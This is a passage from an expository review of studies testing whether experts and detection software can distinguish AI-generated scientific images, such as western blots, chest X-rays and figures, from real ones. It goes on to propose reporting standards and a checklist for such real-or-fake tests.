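These researchers did worse than the students looking at kidneys, partly because the blots were probably better fakes. They came from a much newer generator, which started from real figures and made several attempts at each. A blot also has less structure than a slice of kidney. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAN-Blot* that faint bands, blurred edges and smooth backgrounds can look artificial to someone used to photographs but are normal in real blots. Luo and colleagues suggest that reviewers look for biological mistakes instead, such as bands at the wrong molecular weight.

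Shao and colleagues built GAN-Blot, a program that generates entirely new blots, with separate inputs to control the bands and the background. Two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher who had served on misconduct investigations inspected the results, as did nine image-processing engineers who didn't work with blots. The table compares GAN-Blot with four other generators.

| Generator | Images | Fakes caught by the three experts | Fakes caught by the nine engineers |
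|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-Blot | 75 | 19% | 12% |
| StyleGAN2-JS | 50 | 26% | 43% |
| CycleGAN | 50 | 90% | 78% |
| ControlNet | 52 | 90% | 53% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The paper describes GAN-Blot's images as able to fool experts, but it reports no false-alarm rate, so it can't show whether the experts could tell them from real images at all.

The experts caught far more of ControlNet's fakes, while the engineers caught more of StyleGAN2-JS's. A difference in how readily the groups call an image fake can't explain both results, because the more suspicious group would catch more of both kinds. Shao and colleagues suggest that the engineers recognized typical flaws of image generators but overlooked bands and backgrounds that a biologist would find implausible. Journals might therefore benefit from having both kinds of expert look at a suspicious figure, although this is tentative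 because the study had only three experts.

The experts also judged whether each image's bands and background were realistic. They found something unrealistic in 44% of GAN-Blot's images, more than twice as many as they called synthetic. Like some of the radiologists in the chest X-ray study by Wang and colleagues, they may have noticed oddities that didn't seem enough to call the image fake. A reviewer who asked the authors about every odd-looking blot might catch more fakes than one who tried to decide which were AI-generated, but would also query some real ones.

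### What software finds in blots and figures

Some AI detectors can find differences in blots that reviewers miss. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free online detectors on 48 blots generated with ChatGPT in 2024 and 48 real ones from papers published in 2015. He cropped all the blots to four lanes and saved them in the same format. Luo and colleagues tested two of the same detectors on their altered images, along with AI or Not, whose maker advertised that the product had beaten Tordjman's radiologists.

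| Detector | AUC on blots generated in 2024 | AUC on blots and tumor images altered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Illuminarty | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Hive Moderation | 0.51 | – |
| AI or Not | – | 0.79 |

The readers in Luo's study were guessing on images where AI or Not had an AUC of 0.79, so the images did contain traces of the forgery. Is It AI? may have scored lower on the newer images because the generator was better, because altered images differ from wholly generated ones, or because the company changed the detector between the two studies.

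Is It AI? had an AUC of 0.90, but it flagged 46% of the real blots along with 96% of the fake ones. Gosselin calculated that if one blot in 200 were fake, only about 1% of the blots it flagged would be fake. When he cropped the same blots from four lanes to two, the detector caught 58% of the fakes and flagged 8% of the real ones. Cropping lowered all the scores, so fewer images passed the fixed 50% cutoff, but the detector separated the two groups equally well and its AUC stayed at 0.90. An editor who relied on that cutoff could get a different verdict on a figure just by cropping it.

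GAN-Blot's images were much harder for software to detect. Shao and colleagues ran six general-purpose detectors on 360 generated blots that they had inspected for plausibility, and none caught more than 19%. Effort, which caught 19%, flagged real blots more often than fakes, at 29% to 34% depending on where the real blots came from. Another detector, RINE, caught 31% of randomly selected GAN-Blot images but 11% of the inspected ones. Choosing images that looked plausible to people had apparently made them harder for RINE to detect too.

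Many publishers use commercial programs such as Proofig and Imagetwin to screen figures. Shao and colleagues submitted one set of example blots to both, and neither reported any AI-generated images. Chemistry World describes a similar check on the fake nanomaterials. Proofig missed all of them when Mike Rossner, an image-integrity consultant, ran it, but flagged one figure when the company's chief executive did. The chief executive explained that the company sets the program to raise very few false alarms, which protects honest authors but lets some fakes through. These trials used only a handful of images, so they can't give a detection rate.

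Training detection software on the right kind of image helps a great deal, but only under favorable conditions. For *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 72,965 real figures from scientific papers and generated 150,807 fakes with two recent image models, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5. They first tested nine existing detectors without extra training, and none caught more than about 15% of the fakes. The paper lists LGrad as the best, with an average accuracy of 53.7%, but its averages appear to have been calculated in two different ways. If real and fake figures count equally for every detector, NPR is slightly better, at 54.1%.

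The best detector was again Effort, which reached an average accuracy of 95.6% after training on fakes from both models. When the researchers trained it only on Nano Banana's figures, it caught 98% of those but only 28% of GPT's. The version trained on both fell to 72% accuracy when the researchers saved the test figures as lightly compressed JPEGs. It may have relied on fine pixel patterns that compression removes. The experiment itself may have introduced some of those patterns, because the researchers resized the fakes to match the real figures.

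A journal would therefore have to keep retraining its detector as new image models appear, and test it on figures that have been through the journal's own submission system. Unless it does both, the detector not flagging a figure is weak evidence that the figure is real.

### Analysts before and after a half-hour lesson

Shortly after a small earthquake in England in December 2025, a social media account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, use this example to show that one misjudged image can disrupt essential services. They tested 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024.

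Each analyst judged 40 images of people, took a 30-minute lesson and then judged another 40. The researchers had paired fakes from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion with real photographs of similar scenes. The analysts could zoom in and take as much time as they wanted. Half saw one set of images first, and half saw the other set first.

An expert taught the lesson using 50 fakes and seven real images. It covered five kinds of mistake: impossible anatomy, an artificial style, objects that couldn't work, violations of physics such as inconsistent shadows, and scenes that made no historical or cultural sense. The expert also warned the analysts against relying too much on any single clue.

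The analysts were right 72% of the time before the lesson, and their accuracy rose by 9 points afterwards (interval 2.7 to 15.4). They improved mostly by mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes. Accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, which implies a gain of only about 4 points on fakes.

After the training, the analysts caught at least as many fakes as before while flagging fewer real images. That answers the main objection to such training, which is that it may only make people more suspicious, because a change in criterion alone can't produce both results. If the analysts had started at 72% accuracy on both real and fake images, their d′ would have risen from about 1.2 to 1.8.

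Other training has had less clear results. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and others (2025) in which people either learned about visible flaws in generated faces or saw how a program makes them. The table also lists the two radiologists who studied typical flaws in fake CT slices.

| Training | Change in fakes caught | Change in real images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour lesson, 32 analysts | About +4 points | −14 points |
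| Lessons on generated faces (Chen and others) | Nearly +20 points | +5 points |
| Study of flaws in CT slices, two radiologists | +15 points | No change |

Whether the changes in Chen's experiment reflect greater skill depends on the participants' starting rates. Suppose they initially caught 50% of the fakes and flagged 30% of the real faces. Greater suspicion alone would raise both rates by about 20 points, so a rise of only 5 points in false alarms would show that they had become more skilled. But if they had initially flagged only 2% of the real faces, greater suspicion alone could produce almost exactly the reported changes. Studies of training should therefore publish both rates, or d′, from before and after training, not just the improvement.

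Kamali and colleagues report that several other lessons about flaws in fake faces also improved detection of fakes but lowered accuracy on real faces, even among super-recognizers. A written checklist of clues without example pictures made no significant difference. It's unclear why the analysts improved mainly on real images. The warning against relying on one clue may have helped, or they may have started out too suspicious, perhaps because their job is to question information.

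The study of analysts had no control group that judged both sets of images without the lesson, so practice on the first 40 images could explain part of the improvement. The interval for the improvement on real images, 0.7 to 27.7 points, also includes very small gains. A few test images had appeared in the lesson, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them.

We also can't infer much from this result about experts who judge other kinds of material. Tan and colleagues found that people were unreliable at judging photographs of the kind used as legal evidence. Two admissions assessors in Ramos's review recognized nearly all the AI-written personal statements, while language instructors usually failed to identify machine translations. Assessors who read many genuine statements may notice when one sounds wrong, but neither result shows how well a peer reviewer would recognize a machine-written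 paper.

Training on flaws also becomes outdated. The analysts learned to look for deformed hands, garbled lettering and plastic-looking skin, which were common in AI-generated images in 2024. Someone who still looks for those flaws could become too confident that a picture without them is real. Repeating the test with images from a newer generator would show whether the analysts had learned a general way of examining pictures or only the typical flaws of three programs.

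## Reporting a test and judging a published one

Some of the results above are unclear only because a number is missing. Accounts of the nanomaterials survey give an accuracy but not the share of scientists who answered "unsure", and the GAN-Blot paper gives the share of fakes caught but no false-alarm rate. Reporting guidelines in medicine are meant to prevent such gaps, but the main ones were written for other kinds of study.

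### Four guidelines and what they leave out

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is the general guideline for reporting studies of medical tests. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every report should include. It suits a real-or-fake test fairly well if we treat fakery as the disease and the expert's judgment as the medical test. Researchers would have to state their hypothesis, explain their sample size, tabulate the answers against the truth, give confidence intervals and report how they handled indeterminate results, which would include "unsure" answers. Bossuyt and colleagues added the hypothesis because researchers without one can interpret their results too generously.

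Two newer guidelines deal with AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD and has 40 items, 18 of them new or modified. Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues' 2024 update of the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* has 44 items. Both are for studies in which AI interprets images. In a real-or-fake test, AI makes the images and people interpret them, so many of the items don't apply or apply to the wrong thing.

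The most useful advice on readers comes from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a nonbinding guide for companies that sell software for marking possible abnormalities on scans. It asks them to fix the hypothesis and success criteria beforehand, justify the numbers of readers and cases, and report intervals that allow for variation among readers and among cases. It also warns that readers may change their behavior if they can tell that disease is unusually common in the test.

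| Guideline | Written for | Useful for a real-or-fake test | No separate item on |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | Any medical test | Hypothesis, sample size, table of answers, intervals, registration, funding | Number of readers, results for each reader, warnings |
| STARD-AI, 2025 | AI that makes diagnoses | Software version, whether the test set has a realistic share of disease, commercial interests, access to data | The same, and how somebody made and chose the fakes |
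| CLAIM, 2024 update | AI models for medical images | Source of any synthetic images, image processing, selection of images | What readers knew about the images |
| FDA, 2022 | Software that helps clinicians find abnormalities | Choice and number of readers, randomization, random readers and cases | Generators, warnings about fakes |

None of the four has an item on the margin for claiming that readers can't tell real artifacts from generated ones. The FDA's advice also needs adapting, because it is meant for studies in which readers do the same task with and without a device, and a real-or-fake test usually has no such comparison. The FDA also recommends that readers practice with the rating scale, but in a two-phase study they have to wait until after the unwarned reading.

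### Weak reporting where the methods are established

Radiologists have used multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies for decades, but many reports still omit basic information. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 MRMC studies in which radiologists looked for cancer with and without help from AI. The number of readers ranged from 2 to 18, with a median of 5.5.

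The reviewers had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, and the concerns were serious in four of them. They were mainly about radiologists judging the same scans twice, which doesn't happen in a real-or-fake test with a single reading. The information missing from the studies is more relevant to such a test. Zhao and colleagues could work out the numbers of right and wrong answers for only 23 studies, and only one of those clearly stated the threshold for calling a scan positive. Only two of the 34 studies gave an interval for the difference that AI made.

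Reporting results in a table is safer than reporting them in a sentence, as an error in the review shows. For one analysis, the table lists sensitivity as 61% without AI and 74% with it, but the text reports these figures as the sensitivity and specificity with AI.

Reporting guidelines help, but only modestly. Bossuyt and colleagues report that after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, papers improved by an average of 1.4 items. Journals can achieve more by making the guideline mandatory. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared papers in the journal *Radiology* from 2015 with papers from 2019, when STARD was compulsory. The share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%. Authors can also submit incomplete checklists. In one filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence)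 checklist*, the lines for sample size, registration, protocol and data availability are blank.

### A checklist for real-or-fake tests

Zhao and colleagues call for a guideline specific to MRMC studies. Even with such a guideline, a real-or-fake test would need further reporting items. The list below follows the order in which the work is done. It is meant to be used with STARD, so it omits general items such as funding.

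| | What to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim: which readers, which kind of fake, which practical use | A result applies only to the kinds of readers and items in the test |
| 2 | The hypothesis, margin and main analysis, with proof that they came before the data | Anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin to fit it |
| 3 | The number of readers and the reason for it, their specialties and workload, and how they joined | "Expert" can mean anyone from a student to a specialist |
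| 4 | The source and dates of the real items, and the evidence that they are real | If a "real" item is a forgery, a correct answer counts as a false alarm |
| 5 | The generator's name, version, settings and prompts, the dates of use, and whether the fakes are whole or altered | Companies change models without changing their names |
| 6 | How many fakes the researchers made, how many they discarded, and who chose | The best of ten attempts is harder to detect than the first |
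| 7 | All processing of both groups, and any check for giveaways | Readers may recognize how somebody prepared the files |
| 8 | What readers heard about fakes, word for word, and when | Results from warned readers don't show what unwarned ones would notice |
| 9 | The share of fakes, and what readers knew about it | Prevalence affects accuracy and can affect the criterion |
| 10 | The question, possible answers, display, time limit, patient details and feedback | Each can make the same fakes easier or harder to detect |
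| 11 | For each reader, the fakes caught and missed, the real items accepted and rejected, and any skipped or unsure answers | An average can hide one excellent reader among several who are guessing |
| 12 | The false-alarm rate next to every sensitivity, with "fake" as the positive answer | A high sensitivity may only mean that readers were suspicious of everything |
| 13 | Whether the analysis treats readers, items or both as random | This determines whether the conclusion covers other readers and other items |
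| 14 | An interval for the main result, from that same analysis | A score near guessing may come from unskilled readers or from a small test |
| 15 | Where to get the items and answers, or the reason for withholding them | Other people can look for giveaways, redo the analysis and repeat the test |

If a paper has room for only one extra table, that table should give the counts in item 11, because anyone can calculate the other measures from them.

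It's best not to turn the list into a score, because the items aren't equally important. Without the false-alarm rate, we often can't interpret a result at all, whereas a missing time limit usually leaves only a minor doubt. Tejani and colleagues note that people have scored papers with CLAIM, although it wasn't designed for that.

### Releasing the items and answers

The answers are the easier part to release. A file that lists every reader's answer to every item lets others calculate how much the result depends on which items were in the test, and it's of almost no use to a forger. The main risk is to the readers' privacy. In a study with four radiologists, colleagues may recognize the one with 20 years of experience, so the researchers should ask the readers for consent.

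Releasing the images has more serious drawbacks. Someone could submit a published fake as their own X-ray, or study which fakes deceived the most readers and copy the prompts. How much this helps a forger depends on what they could already do. Wang and colleagues used publicly available commercial models, so their fakes would give a forger little beyond a few tested prompts. A specialized program that can erase a nodule from a complete CT scan would help a forger much more than examples of its output, and researchers can release the scans without the program.

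Publishing the images also makes them less useful for later tests, because companies can train their detectors on them. A high score is then weak evidence that a detector can spot new fakes. The benefit of open release is that a product and the radiologists can be compared on images from the same study. In May 2026, AI or Not tested its detector on the X-rays that Tordjman's team had made public.

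For this reason, the FDA discourages companies from repeatedly testing software on the same cases. Companies that reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each is used, log access and recruit new readers each time. Developers should see only summary results.

A reasonable compromise is to publish all the answers and a random sample of the images, and to give the remaining images and the most effective prompts only to researchers who apply for them. An archive or journal should judge the applications, because the original team may not want to help its critics. The hospital's privacy rules may already determine whether real scans can be shared.

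### Getting the wording right

The 41% figure from Tordjman's study shows how easily a percentage can be misread. It is the share of radiologists who noticed AI-generated X-rays before any warning. RSNA's press release says that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which could mean 41% of the radiologists or 41% of the images. Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays* correctly refers to 41% of the readers. AI or Not mistook the figure for the share of fakes identified and added that this share later rose to about 75%.

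The first figure is a share of radiologists and the second is a share of answers, so comparing them does not show that a warning nearly doubled the radiologists' performance. A radiologist who noticed a single fake among the 77 would count towards the 41% just as much as one who noticed them all. An accurate version would be: "Before any warning, seven of 17 radiologists noticed that some X-rays were AI-generated. The study did not measure how many of the fakes they noticed."

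The same company's announcement that its detector caught 100% of the fakes is also incomplete. Overall accuracy was 95%, so all the errors must have been false alarms. If half of the images were real, the detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones. At that rate, if one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, only about 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

The table suggests wordings for four invented studies of radiologists. The first two are both null results, but they justify different conclusions.

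| Result | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| Null, inconclusive | "Eight radiologists had an average AUC of 0.55 (90% interval 0.49 to 0.61). We did not show that radiologists can detect these fakes, and we could not rule out skill above the limit of 0.60 that we set in advance." |
| Null, equivalence shown | "The average AUC was 0.51 (90% interval 0.47 to 0.56), within the limits of 0.40 and 0.60 that we set in advance. Any skill that radiologists like these have on average at detecting fakes from this generator is too small to matter for the use we studied." |
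| Moderate | "After a warning, radiologists caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 20% of the real X-rays (AUC 0.78, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.86). They can often tell these fakes from real X-rays, but they miss many and raise too many false alarms for screening." |
| Strong | "After a warning, radiologists caught 90% of the fakes (95% interval 82% to 96%) and wrongly flagged 2% of the real X-rays (1% to 4%). This met the standard we set in advance. We did not test whether they would notice these fakes without a warning." |

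All four wordings specify who was tested and on what. "Experts cannot distinguish AI images from real ones" omits both. "Indistinguishable" is an even broader claim, because it implies that software and better readers would also fail. "Significantly better than chance" leaves out how many fakes the radiologists caught.

### The checklist applied to a chest X-ray study

The study by Wang and colleagues is a good example to assess because it reports more than most studies do. It names its generators, gives the number of images in every group and counts false alarms.

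| | Reported | Missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Whether radiologists can detect chest X-rays from two named models, made in two ways | Which radiologists the four are supposed to represent |
| 2. Hypothesis and margin | A general aim | A hypothesis, a margin and a registration |
| 3. Readers | Four board-certified radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience | Their specialties and workload, and why there were four |
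| 4. Real items | 320 X-rays from one hospital's archive, with findings from the original reports | Dates |
| 5. Generator | Both models' names, with prompts and settings in a supplement; all the fakes are whole images | Dates of use |
| 6. Choice of fakes | All 1,280 fakes, one per patient for each model and method | Whether any image needed a second attempt |
| 7. Preparation | Square images throughout; real X-rays exported as JPGs, fakes as PNGs | A check for giveaways |
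| 8. Warning | Readers knew that they were looking for AI-made images | The exact instructions |
| 9. Prevalence | 80% fake, which the readers did not know; the paper discusses the possible effects | – |
| 10. Task | One image at a time, two possible answers, with patient details | Display, zoom and time limits |
| 11. Each reader's results | A chart of individual detection rates, and exact figures for the paired test | A table of the four counts for each reader |
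| 12. False alarms | 7.6%, with "fake" as the positive answer | – |
| 13. Random factors | Readers and patients both random when comparing kinds of fake | The same for telling fakes from real X-rays |
| 14. Interval | Intervals for the odds ratios and pooled detection rates | An interval showing how other radiologists might do |
| 15. Release | An offer to answer inquiries | The images and individual answers |

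The gaps in items 11, 13 and 14 matter most. The paired test provides some of the missing counts, because each radiologist's pairs contained exactly the image-conditioned fakes (those made from a prompt and a real X-ray) that the radiologist had missed. Across both models, the four radiologists had caught 43%, 30%, 51% and 12% of these fakes, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 61% for the average catch rate among similar radiologists.

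The same counts weaken one of the paper's comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that image-conditioned fakes from the Gemini model were easier to detect than those from the GPT model (p < 0.001). Their analysis allowed for differences in how readily radiologists called a fake synthetic, but they apparently assumed that the choice of model affected every radiologist equally. All four radiologists caught more of Gemini's fakes than of GPT's, by 6, 1, 10 and 14 percentage points. But treating the four as a sample of radiologists gives an average difference of 8 points, with an interval from −1 to 17 (p = 0.07). Other radiologists may well find GPT's fakes harder to detect too, but four readers are too few to establish that.

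The paper's main finding is that fakes are harder to detect when they start from a real X-ray. We can't repeat this check for that finding because the article has no table of each radiologist's answers on the fakes made from a prompt alone. The difference between the two kinds of fakes is much larger, though, at 22 points, and it appeared for both models and all four diseases.

The remaining gaps limit the conclusion less. The difference in file format probably had little effect, and the missing dates would matter mainly to someone repeating the study with the same model versions. The lack of a margin would be serious if the paper claimed that radiologists were guessing, but it claims only that the fakes "may appear visually authentic to radiologists". That is fair, since the radiologists accepted more than half of the fakes as real.

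The study therefore supports claims only about these four radiologists and about chest X-rays from this hospital and these two models. The radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, which made up 80% of the images. They called 45.0% of the fakes and 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. As a group they did better than guessing, but they missed 44% of the fakes made from a written prompt alone and 66% of those made from a prompt and a real X-ray.
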